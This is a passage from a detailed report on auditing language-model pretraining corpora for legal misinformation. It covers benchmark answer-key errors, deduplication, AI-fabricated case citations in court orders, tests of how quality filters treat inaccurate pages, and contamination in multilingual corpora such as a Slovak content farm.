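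The annotators first asked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the key. They looked for each question's original source online. If they found it, they considered the answer given there but still made their own judgement, and if not, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on government sites. The results for the three law subjects were:

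| Verdict | Professional law | International law | Jurisprudence | All of MMLU (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 82% | 95% | 99% | 93.5% |
| Unclear question or options | 5% | 0% | 1% | 2.9% |
| No right answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Several right answers | 11% | 3% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Wrong key | 2% | 2% | 0% | 1.4% |

Only two of the 100 professional-law questions had a clearly wrong answer key. Because the sample is small, the true rate across all 1,534 questions could be from about 0.6% to 7%, by Wilson's method. The rate in virology was much higher, at 33%.

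Questions with several right answers were the more common fault in professional law, appearing about seven times as often as in MMLU overall. Gema and colleagues do not explain each of the 11 cases, but they note that the questions assume US law without saying so and may go out of date. A question that doesn't name a state can have two right answers if the states' rules differ. An auditor would describe many of these questions as claims that don't state a jurisdiction or date.

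Several things make 2% an unreliable estimate of the error rate of legal dumps. Students choosing questions for a test probably avoided the worst sites, and free practice questions contain no planted errors, so dumps could well be less accurate. However, some of MMLU's errors were never on the web, because its creators introduced them when transferring the questions, for instance by recording answer B as C. Gema and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement in only five subjects, such as virology and formal logic, so it is unknown for law. MMLU-Redux also counts each question once, while a dump's wrong answer may be on fifty sites.

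*From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), a similar Korean project, sorts the faults in an exam benchmark into missing context, answers given away in the question, notation errors and unclear wording. It has no category for wrong answer keys, so it doesn't provide a second figure for them.

Gema and colleagues also found a possible sign that models learn flawed answer keys. On MMLU's professional law questions, models matched the key at least as often when the question was flawed as when it was sound. The researchers suggest that the models may have memorised the questions during pretraining. The evidence for this is weak in law, because 11 of the 18 flawed questions had several right answers, and a model could match the key on those by knowing the law.

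They also tested whether models could find the flawed questions. On professional law, the best of four models scored 32 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Those models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. Still, an auditor who wants a model to code pages should first test it on pages that lawyers have coded.

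### How errors spread

A wrong claim can spread by exact copying, paraphrase, machine translation or AI rewriting. Exact deduplication, the standard method, finds only the first. Some developers also search for near-duplicates, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of short word sequences in two texts. J is the number of sequences that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. A typical threshold for near-duplicates is a J of 0.8.

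The invented sentences "A company must report every data breach to the regulator within 72 hours" and "Firms have 72 hours to tell the regulator about any data breach" both omit the exception. Together they contain 20 different pairs of adjacent words and share three ("data breach", "the regulator" and "72 hours"), so their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.15 and deduplication would keep both. But two 500-word pages that differ only in whether the deadline is 72 or 96 hours would have a similarity of about 0.99 and count as duplicates.

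Near-duplicates also survive deduplication in practice. Perełkiewicz and Poświata cite a study of two corpora that had already been deduplicated, which found that near-duplicates made up 3.04% of C4, a web corpus, and 13.63% of RealNews, a corpus of news articles.

A translated page shares almost no word sequences with the original, so their similarity is close to zero. The translation may also have garbled some figures. With AI rewriting, one person can easily turn a wrong article into hundreds of paraphrased pages that look like independent confirmation. But AI rewriting doesn't always make matters worse. The AI-generated summary of Article 33 on DATUREX's site kept the exception that AuditFront's opening sentence lacks.

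To find reworded copies, an auditor has to search for the claim instead of the wording. For the invented error about the Munich clinic, the auditor would look for pages where "GDPR", "patients" and "60 days" appear close together, then repeat the search with equivalent terms in other languages. Someone must read the results, because some pages will correctly describe American law. Unusual errors like this one are the easiest to trace. Few writers would give European clinics 60 days without copying the error, whereas many could omit the exception to Article 33 independently.

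Counting each copy separately helps measure a model's exposure to an error, because the model may train on every copy that remains. But a hundred rewrites of one article are still only one piece of evidence about what the law is.

### Invented cases in court orders

Chatbots sometimes produce convincing citations to court decisions that do not exist. If a lawyer includes one in a filing and a judge relies on it, the invented case gains the authority of a real court.

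A Georgia trial court refused to reopen a divorce case in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025), writing for the state's Court of Appeals, vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised the husband's lawyer. Freed (2025), in *Georgia court confronts lawyer’s apparent use of AI*, reports that the lawyer had cited fictitious cases to the trial court, which put two of them into its order, and that the lawyer cited more on appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, adds that a lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as is common in many state courts. The use of AI is likely but unproven.

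*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a federal judge's order of July 2025 that temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, cited declarations from four people who may not exist, and attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it. The judge later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which the court then issued by mistake.

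The court replaced the order with a corrected version that still cited a non-existent appeals court case. The news outlet Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation the same month. In October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a later injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge, without deciding whether the state law was constitutional.

Opposing lawyers caught errors in both cases, but that safeguard can fail if both sides rely on the same tools. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which lawyers on both sides used AI in their arguments.

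Orders like these are a problem for an auditor because legal databases collect court orders, and a corpus developer would normally count them among the most reliable documents. Withdrawing an order doesn't remove every copy. The Mississippi court took its original order off the public docket, but a copy remained because the state's lawyers had attached it to a later motion. Articles that expose an invented case may also repeat its name, so a model could learn the citation from an accurate page.

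Nobody has traced a model's answer to either order. But a court's reliance on a case does not prove that the case exists. An auditor has to find the decision in the records of the court that supposedly issued it and check that any quoted words appear there. The auditor also needs to check whether a higher court has set aside the order that cites the case.

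## Testing whether quality filters remove the bad pages

A page that misstates the law can affect a model only if it gets past the filters that developers apply to a crawl. The designers of the common quality filters had aims other than checking accuracy, so an auditor has to test what a filter does to wrong legal claims.

### What the filters measure

Heuristic filters measure the layout of a page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they chose theirs for FineWeb. They deduplicated one crawl from 2013 in two different ways, and one of the resulting versions contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. They calculated more than 50 statistics for both versions, such as average line length, looked for the values at which the two differed most, and trained small models to see which cut-offs helped. Three new rules survived.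 They remove a page if:

- 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation,
- repeated lines make up 10% or more of its characters, or
- 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens. They should work well on spam pages made up of keywords and links. But they could also remove an official table of court fees, because it has short lines and little punctuation, and they would keep a content farm's article written in full paragraphs.

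The FineWeb-Edu classifier estimates a web page's educational value. To build it, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They instructed the model to focus on knowledge at the level of primary and middle school because it would otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages whose predicted rating rounds to 3 or more, which reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. On 50,000 pages held back for testing, the smaller model had an F1 score of 82%, which measures agreement with Llama's ratings, not with a teacher's or a lawyer's.

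The small model also scores a page on roughly its first 400 words, because the text-analysis model it is built on takes in at most 512 tokens. An error further down a long legal article probably has no effect on the score.

The DCLM classifier measures a page's likeness to two kinds of text, both described in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The first is OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training assistants. The second is a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each paired with its highest-voted answers. Random web pages serve as the contrasting examples. Readers of the forum vote for answers they find clear, and few of them could check a point of law.

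The classifier is a simple one, and its arithmetic shows how little a single fact can matter. It looks at individual words and, because this worked better in the tests for *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, at pairs of adjacent words. Training gives each word and pair a weight aᵢ, which is positive if it is typical of the good examples. The score of a page with N words and pairs is then:

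s = σ((a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a 500-word page, N is 999 (500 words and 499 pairs). Changing "72 hours" to "96 hours" replaces one word and the two pairs that contain it. The other 996 items stay the same, so the average barely changes.

### A false page that passes

Suppose a content farm publishes a page of paragraphs like this one:

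> *Invented:* "How long does a company have to report a data breach? Under Article 33 of the GDPR, it must tell the regulator within 96 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The clock starts when the company finds out, not when the attack happens. A company that misses the deadline has to explain why."

The page's only mistake is the number, which should be 72. The heuristic rules give no reason to remove it, since its lines are long, end in punctuation and don't repeat. The page explains a rule in plain words, so it could earn a good educational rating. Llama might have given such a page a lower rating if it had detected the error, but its task was to rate usefulness for teaching. The short question and direct answer also resemble the text the DCLM classifier selects.

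A regulator's formal guidance could score worse on both classifiers, because it is dense and written for specialists. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) found that a different quality classifier, which Google used for its own models, gave low scores to biomedical papers, academic writing and computer code. They warn that such filters may remove a lot of useful specialist text. They don't report the same problem for legal text, but much of it is at least as technical.

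### Which kinds of page gain and lose

The effect of a classifier on a type of page can be expressed as an amplification factor, which is the type's share of the corpus after filtering divided by its share before. A factor above 1 means that the filter favours that type. Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to their corpus of 200 billion tokens, kept the top-scoring 30 billion each time, and compared the mix of topics and formats:

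| Category | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu (factor) | Share after DCLM (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% (0.2) | 1.4% (0.6) |
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | 2.2% (0.7) | 3.3% (1.1) |
| Legal Notices | 0.6% | 0.2% (0.3) | 0.1% (0.2) |
| FAQ | 0.4% | 0.5% (1.3) | 0.9% (2.4) |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | 1.2% (1.5) | 2.6% (3.2) |

The researchers calculated the factors from the unrounded shares, so dividing the figures in the table gives slightly different results. Because heuristic filtering and deduplication came before the classifiers, the factors measure only the classifiers' effect.

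Both classifiers reduce spam, but FineWeb-Edu removes much more of it. If topic and format are still independent after filtering, legal spam falls from about 0.07% of the corpus to about 0.01% under FineWeb-Edu and 0.05% under DCLM. Most of the legal notices the filters remove are presumably terms of service and privacy policies, whose loss matters little.

FineWeb-Edu also reduces the share of legal text as a whole. Its factor for Finance & Business, where WebOrganizer puts tax and regulation, is 0.5. Penedo and colleagues noticed the same tendency when they grouped a sample of pages by subject. The "Business, Finance, Law" group shrank, while "History, Culture, Politics" grew. The filter therefore removes legal spam along with some legal text that an auditor might want to keep.

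The DCLM filter raises the combined share of question-and-answer forums and FAQs from 1.2% of the corpus to 3.5%, and FineWeb-Edu raises it to 1.7%. The total amount of this text still falls, because both filters discard about 85% of all tokens. But DCLM keeps about half of the forum text and a third of the FAQ text, compared with a tenth of the spam. Developers usually train on a fixed number of tokens, so when a format's share triples, the model trains on about three times as much of it.

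This is a reason to worry about exam dumps, but it isn't a measurement of them. Dumps may make up a tiny part of the question-and-answer format, which covers sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange. Their other likely label is structured data, whose share DCLM slightly reduces (a factor of 0.9). The effect on content farms is just as hard to determine. If their articles count as personal blogs or listicles, they belong to formats whose shares DCLM leaves roughly unchanged (1.1 and 1.0) and FineWeb-Edu reduces a little (0.7 and 0.9). Those are averages for large formats, and the factor for content farms could be quite different.

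### Exam questions among ordinary pages

An experiment in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, comes closer to testing how filters treat exam dumps. The researchers took 35 questions from well-known tests of language models. Fifteen came from MMLU, in subjects such as anatomy and computer security, and ten from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers wrote up each question as a page with its answer options and solution, mixed these pages with 99,965 from FineWeb, and had four classifiers rank all 100,000.

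The DCLM classifier placed all 25 of these questions in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only the top 5% of pages would retain every one while discarding 95% of everything else, so their share of the corpus would rise by a factor of 20:

1 / 0.05 = 20

If the filter kept 10% of pages, as it did for the DCLM corpus, the factor would be 10. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also tended to rank the exam questions high, though less consistently. The researchers' own classifier did not, and it had been trained on ratings of general quality, including accuracy, clarity and grammar, rather than on educational value or likeness to questions and answers. It still can't be relied on to check facts, because those ratings, like Essential AI's correctness label, came from a model that was given only the page.

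A factor of 10 or 20 is much higher than the 3.2 for question-and-answer forums. Forum threads contain digressions and jokes, whereas each test page held only one question and its solution. A real exam dump probably falls in between. It may have hundreds of questions on a page, menus around them, and only a letter for each answer. The experiment included no questions about law, and all the solutions were the official ones. Repeating it with the wrong option marked as correct would show whether the correctness of the answer affects the ranking.

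*Gaperon* also gives evidence that exam pages pass quality filters in practice. The researchers found an educational website in the DCLM corpus that reproduces many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. They also searched the training data of two versions of OLMo, an open model, for the exact wording of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the data for the first version and 24% in the data for the second, whose developers had used the DCLM classifier. Some matches are false alarms, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two corpora differ in other ways, so the classifier may explain only part of the increase.

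### How much bad text survives

Amplification factors describe types of page. Two studies from 2026 instead followed specific unwanted text through the filters to see how much was left.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments on web pages. They also trained models on such text, but their survival rates are what matter for judging filters. Working on saved copies of real pages, they replaced existing comments with short test comments and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Of the pages whose test comments survived text extraction, 28.8% passed the heuristic filters. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, which keep English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Together that makes:

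0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

The filters let through 5.5% of the pages, compared with 7.2% of pages that still had their original comments. The researchers did not consider the difference significant. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment of about 40 words is a small part of most pages. They will therefore usually keep or remove a wrong answer about data breaches in a comment section along with the article above it.

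Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested text and code that opponents of AI serve to crawlers to spoil training data. Three people examined 164 samples of the code and found defects in 66.5% of them, including broken logic and calls to functions that don't exist. A filter developed for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the samples it passed, 65.2% were defective, nearly the same proportion as before filtering.

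The result was different for nonsense pages, which some site owners generate automatically to trap crawlers in mazes. The sentences on these pages are grammatical in places but make no sense overall. When Zhang and colleagues ran archived maze pages through their reconstruction of the FineWeb filters, 3.0% survived, compared with 8.7% of ordinary pages from the raw crawl, even though most of the ordinary pages were not in English. They also searched part of the published FineWeb corpus, covering two crawls. Those crawls had saved a total of 36 maze pages, and the search found one.

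A false legal explainer seems more like the defective code than the maze pages, because the error leaves its form intact. But the results for code may not apply to legal text, and the results for prose were less clear. The source that supplied the code also produced prose, much of it in the style of technical documentation, and 41.8% of the samples contained an invented fact. The filters for C4, an older web corpus, kept 50.8% of the samples, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. Most of the removals came from one rule about the proportion of words that contain letters, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so the low figures don't show that the filters detected the errors.

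The classifiers themselves did no better at detecting the false prose. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for a sample of FineWeb. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of it above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

Some ordinary spam also passes the filters. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used a language model to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents, which had already passed the heuristic filters. After the researchers checked and merged the labels, 14% of the lines counted as low quality, including 2.23% labelled as promotion or spam. Another low-quality category, "Legal & Administrative Content", held 0.91% of the lines. The researchers wanted continuous prose from the main part of a page, so it made sense to remove copyright notices. But a developer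 who applied the same categories to a legal corpus could remove some of the text of the law.

### A matched-pair test for legal pages

None of these studies shows how a filter's score for a legal page changes when only the page's accuracy changes. Scoring two otherwise identical versions of a page, one accurate and one inaccurate, would test this.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how a page's style affects its score. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% or 7% of the pages rose above the filter's threshold, which is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. The rewriting changed the scores from two similar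 classifiers even more on average. These figures are approximate because the rewriting model may have added or removed some information by mistake.

The researchers also asked master's students to rate 100 pages using the instructions Llama had received. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, which suggests that the classifier's tendency to reward style came partly from the Llama ratings it was trained on. The gap may be smaller for typical pages, because these 100 were the ones whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

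Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for legal accuracy. It would not be expensive, because the classifiers are public and no model has to be trained. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect accurate pages.** These should be real explainers, checked against the official text, and they should vary in style and subject.
2. **Make a false version of each.** The auditor changes one legal claim and nothing else, for instance by altering a deadline, deleting an exception or substituting another country's rule. The change should come in the first 400 words, or the FineWeb-Edu classifier may never see it.
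3. **Make a harmless variant of each.** Replacing "must notify" with "has to notify" leaves the law as it was. The resulting change in score shows how much the classifier reacts to any small edit.
4. **Run all the versions through the actual filters.** This includes the heuristic rules and the developer's own threshold. Dolma 3, for example, has a different threshold for each topic, so legal pages need the one for their topic.

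The first result is the average difference in score between the true and false versions. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, d̄ the average over n pairs and s_d the standard deviation of the differences, the 95% confidence interval is:

d̄ ± 1.96 × s_d / √n

Comparing each page with a corrected version of itself controls for the large differences between pages, so a few hundred pairs can reveal a small effect. The auditor can then compare that effect with the 0.30 points that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found for style. If correcting the law raised the score by 0.02 points, a false page in an encyclopedic style would score well above a true one in a plain style.

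The score alone doesn't decide whether a page stays. Because of the rounding, FineWeb-Edu keeps pages whose unrounded score is about 2.5 or higher, so a rise from 1.20 to 1.40 changes nothing, while one from 2.49 to 2.51 saves the page. The auditor therefore also needs the pass rates. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 60 of 500 true versions pass and 58 of the false ones. In 55 pairs both versions pass, in five only the true one, and in three only the false one. The difference in pass rates is 0.4 percentage points, and its margin of error depends on the eight pairs with different outcomes:

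1.96 × √(5 + 3 − (5 − 3)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

The filter might therefore remove up to 1.5 percentage points more of the false versions than of the true ones, or up to 0.7 points fewer. Either way, it would be nearly useless for detecting legal errors.

Even so, such a filter could reduce the share of wrong pages in a corpus. False pages on the real web may also be badly written more often than true ones, and a filter that removed bad writing would then remove errors by accident. The matched pairs cannot show this, because they keep the writing constant. For that, the auditor needs the real pages that people have already coded for errors, and compares the pass rate of those with errors to the rate of those without. If 20% of pages contain errors, and 6% of these pass compared with 12% of the others, the share with errors after filtering is:

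(0.20 × 0.06) / (0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.12) ≈ 11%

The comparison of real pages shows whether the filter helps today, and the matched pairs show whether it would still help if the bad pages were better written. Content farms can now easily improve their writing by using language models.

### What better benchmark scores prove

Developers could object that filters are meant to raise models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, and not to meet the criterion applied here. Filters do raise those scores. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their training data. With FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb, the score on MMLU rose from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. Wettig and colleagues found that the average score over nine tests was 51.6% without a classifier, 54.2% with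 FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 55.1% with DCLM's. A model can hardly answer factual questions better by learning more falsehoods, so the filtered text must be better in some respect.

That is a good reason to use the filters, but weak evidence that they can be trusted on law. Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from including more science and encyclopedic articles, and little comes from choosing better pages within each category. Wettig and colleagues trained another model on pages drawn at random from each combination of topic and format, in the same proportions as FineWeb-Edu's selection, and it achieved 84% of the average gain. For DCLM, the same method achieved only 35% of the gain, so its choice of individual pages matters more, but it is unclear what it selects for within a category. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories don't capture factual errors, and suggest that scoring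 individual pages might.

Contamination may also account for part of the gain. A classifier that ranks exam questions in the top 5% will favour any test questions that have leaked onto the web, and a model trained on the pages it selects will do better on those tests. *Gaperon* found that models from several developers scored higher on the MMLU questions that appeared in OLMo's second corpus, by 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points overall. The researchers point out that those questions may simply be easier.

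A filter can also raise test scores while making a model worse at something the tests don't cover. When Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality pages from two corpora, their models answered questions better despite having less data, but also produced more toxic text. Legal accuracy could suffer unnoticed in the same way. Most of the nine tests that Wettig and colleagues used are about common sense or school science. Only MMLU has a substantial number of legal questions, about 1,800 out of 14,042. Its average over 57 subjects can rise by four points while the score on law stays the same or falls.

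## Auditing corpora in languages other than English

Developers tuned the filters described so far on English pages. People also ask legal questions in Slovak, Bosnian and Chinese, and a model's legal knowledge in those languages depends partly on pages that went through other filters, or through the English ones with adjusted settings. A fault that is rare in an English corpus can be common in a smaller one, so an auditor cannot assume that results for English hold for other languages.

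### One pipeline for a thousand languages

FineWeb2 is the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built it by running 96 Common Crawl archives through a single pipeline, which produced text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. They tested the design on nine languages, including Arabic, French and Swahili. For the rest, the pipeline sets cut-offs from statistics on each language's text.

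Language identification often confuses close relatives, and the imbalance between large and small languages makes the results worse. Suppose a crawl holds 10,000 pages in a small language and 10 million in a large one that resembles it. An identifier that recognises every page in the small language, and mistakes only 1% of the large one's pages for it, will collect 10,000 right pages and 100,000 wrong ones. The share of right pages is then:

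10,000 / (10,000 + 100,000) ≈ 9%

Penedo and colleagues report that text in a larger related language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. To estimate this contamination, they counted the documents in each corpus that contained none of the words typical of its language. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents failed this test. They filtered only those languages' corpora again, using lists of the typical words.

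The identifier also gives each page a confidence score, and FineWeb2 drops pages below a threshold t. This depends on the median score M for the language and the standard deviation s:

t = max(0.3, min(0.9, M − s))

The threshold is one standard deviation below the median, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. For Slovak it is 0.667. A threshold like this removes pages that the identifier labels with low confidence, but keeps pages that it mislabels with high confidence.

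Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, checked another multilingual corpus by having native or fluent speakers read random pages. The readers marked pages in the wrong language and "unnatural" ones, such as keyword lists, boilerplate and very obvious machine translation. These are the 95% confidence intervals for some of the languages:

| Corpus | Unnatural text | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|
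| English | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| German | 5–13% | 0–1% |
| French | 10–21% | 0–1% |
| Czech | 24–30% | 0–1% |
| Croatian | 7–14% | 6–12% |
| Serbian | 6–27% | 0–6% |
| Bosnian | 3–8% | 66–75% |

The figures for unnatural text are less certain than the intervals suggest, because readers disagreed about what counts. One Czech reader marked 34% of pages as unnatural and another marked 1%. It is clearer that most of the Bosnian corpus is in Serbian. This matters a great deal for law, because Serbia and Bosnia and Herzegovina have different statutes, courts and regulators. An auditor who checked the "Bosnian" pages against Bosnian law would mark many accurate accounts of Serbian law as errors. The mislabelling may hardly matter for most other purposes, since speakers of the two languages understand each other.

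Quality filters face a different problem, a shortage of good text to learn from. In 70% of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A quality classifier trained on such text would have seen almost no statutes or legal advice. FineWeb2 uses heuristic rules instead, but these also need reference text. For one group of rules, the pipeline picks the cut-off that would remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. Rules of this kind could remove a statute set out in short numbered lines, because it looks little like an encyclopedia article.

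Penedo and colleagues found that corpora built by experts for a single language sometimes produced better models than their own corpus did. This is one argument for national projects. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project, a 140-billion-token Polish corpus that includes legal documents.

Finally, a single spammer has more weight in a small corpus. The Slovak part of FineWeb2 contains a content farm with 1.4 million pages, about 5% of its 26.5 million documents. The same number of pages would be about 0.006% of the 24 billion documents in English FineWeb.

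### The content farm in the Slovak corpus

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an agent (a language model that can use tools) explore the Slovak corpus. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could freely count and group documents by metadata such as web address, crawl date and language score, but could read at most 300 documents per run. The researchers told it to look for systematic defects but did not name any. For each defect, it had to write a rule that picks out the affected documents, so that the researchers could count them across the whole corpus and repeat the check on a later crawl.

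Three runs, costing $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced seven different rules, and all three found the same content farm. The farm uses randomly named subdomains of Firebase, a free hosting service from Google. Its pages consist of scraped fragments about money, news and unrelated questions, and sometimes switch to Czech or Slovenian halfway through. The rule for this farm selects 1,408,437 documents on 2,851 hosts, or 5.32% of the documents in the corpus. They average 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, so they supply 12.3% of its words. The share of words is more relevant to a model because models train on words rather than documents.

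The farm was almost absent before 2022. Its share then grew to 38.7% of the Slovak documents in the 2023-06 crawl, and fell to 0.39% by the last crawl in the corpus, from early 2024. An auditor who sampled only the last crawl would hardly have noticed the farm, even though it would have supplied more than a third of a Slovak corpus built from the 2023-06 crawl alone.

None of the pipeline's signals set these pages apart. Their average language score was 0.98. Deduplication found almost no near-copies, presumably because each page combines its fragments differently. Šuppa and colleagues then applied stricter thresholds than FineWeb2 does, requiring a language score of at least 0.9, at most two near-identical copies, and agreement among three further language identifiers. Of the farm's documents, 86.6% still passed, compared with 52.0% of all the others. The farm's amplification factor would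 therefore be:

0.866 / (0.0532 × 0.866 + 0.9468 × 0.520) ≈ 1.6

Stricter filtering would have raised the farm's share of documents from 5.3% to about 8.6% and discarded nearly half of the remaining Slovak text.

### What a native speaker confirmed

The agent's opinion of a page proves little, so the researchers mixed the selected pages with random ones for comparison, and a native Slovak speaker labelled them without knowing which rule had selected them. A page counted as defective if it was not mainly in Slovak or if it was junk, meaning text that exists to place links, keywords or advertising, or is otherwise unusable.

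| What the rule selects | Share of documents | Defective pages |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free hosting | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam in jumbled sentences | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam made of keywords | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Adult spam on throwaway sites | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Translated health articles | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
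| Random pages | – | 2 of 25 |

The seven rules describe four problems, because the three for adult spam select largely the same pages, as do the two for Czech. The labels support six of the rules, though some only roughly. For the farm, the 95% interval is 51% to 88%, or about 720,000 to 1.24 million defective documents among those selected. The rule covers every page on the two Firebase domains, so deleting them all would also remove some acceptable text.

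Czech pages are hard to separate from Slovak ones, even with several language identifiers combined. On 36 deliberately difficult Slovak sentences, the widely used fastText identifier was right 22% of the time, and two others were right 67% and 69% of the time. The agent's rule therefore flagged text as Czech only when all three identifiers did. In the corpus, the rule still flagged a good deal of text that the native speaker accepted as Slovak.

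The rule that failed picked out 73,835 documents on sites whose addresses begin with "slo.". Most are health articles, and Russian words in the addresses suggest that they were machine-translated from Russian. Only one of the 14 labelled pages counted as defective, about the same rate as for random pages. The articles may still be machine translations, because the labelling instructions accepted "a decent translation" as good text and treated even awkward machine translation as usable. The native speaker also did not check the medical advice. If the articles had been about law, a page describing Russian rules in good Slovak would have passed too.

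### What simple sampling found

Šuppa and colleagues also tested whether the audit needed an agent. They drew four samples of 300 documents, showed each to the same model without tools, and asked it to propose rules. One sample was random. The other three contained, respectively, the pages with the lowest language scores, the pages on which the identifiers disagreed, and the pages with the most near-copies.

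The samples did as well as the agent or better. The sample with the lowest scores led to four rules that the labels supported, for $1.03, while each of the agent's runs led to two or three and cost more than twice as much. Three of the four samples revealed the farm, which was expected for the random sample because 5.32% of 300 is about 16 documents. But the agent provided more information with each rule, including an exact count and an explanation of how the pages had passed the filters. It could also read whole documents, while the model was given only the first 400 characters of each sampled document.

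The result is encouraging for an auditor of legal text only when the problem is large. A random sample of 300 pages has a better than even chance of containing none from a spam network that makes up 0.2% of the corpus. If legal spam is as rare in Slovak as the rough estimate for English, about 0.07%, four in five samples of that size would contain none. The auditor would have to separate out the legal pages first and sample from those.

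The Slovak audit did not do this. Some of the farm's subdomains have names built from the Slovak words for taxes and job vacancies, so a few of its pages may well discuss tax or employment law, but nobody has counted them or checked their content. The researchers also did not train any models, so the farm's effect on a model's Slovak or its knowledge is unknown. One person assigned all 255 labels, 117 of them before the researchers clarified the definition of junk. The labels show how often a rule is right about the pages it selects, but not how many bad pages every rule misses.

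The rules remain useful because they are fast and inexpensive to reapply. All seven run over the 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds because they use only metadata that the pipeline has already produced. Having the model classify every document would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. But a rule tied to one hosting service will not catch a new farm that uses another.

### Two crawls of the South Slavic web

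A comparison of two crawls of neighbouring countries' websites suggests that the Slovak farm was not an isolated case. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) describe CLASSLA-web 2.0, a corpus of 17 billion words in seven South Slavic languages. They gathered it in 2024, using almost the same procedure as for version 1.0, which dates from 2021 and 2022.

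After the automatic cleaning, people checked the websites that contributed the most text and rejected those that were mainly machine translation, automatically generated text or badly garbled characters. In the western languages of the group, such as Slovenian and Croatian, this review removed 1% of the texts from the older crawl. In the 2024 crawl, bad sites among the 250 largest accounted for 15% of the texts.

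The comparison is inexact because reviewers checked only the Slovenian and Croatian sites for version 1.0 but all seven languages for version 2.0, and by 2024 they may have been quicker to suspect that text was machine-generated. Even so, a fifteenfold increase is hard to explain by stricter reviewing alone. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues think the spread of text-generating tools is the likely cause but did not test this. The true share of bad text in 2024 was probably above 15%, because nobody reviewed the smaller sites.

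One person can feasibly review 250 sites per language, and the team has published its lists of rejected sites, so an auditor can search FineWeb2 for them. However, the reviewers judged whether a site was generally fit to keep and did not check its facts, so they would have accepted a law firm's outdated newsletter.

Audits of this kind also go out of date quickly. On average, 82% of the texts in version 2.0 did not appear in version 1.0, so a clean result for the 2021 web would have been a poor guide to the web three years later.

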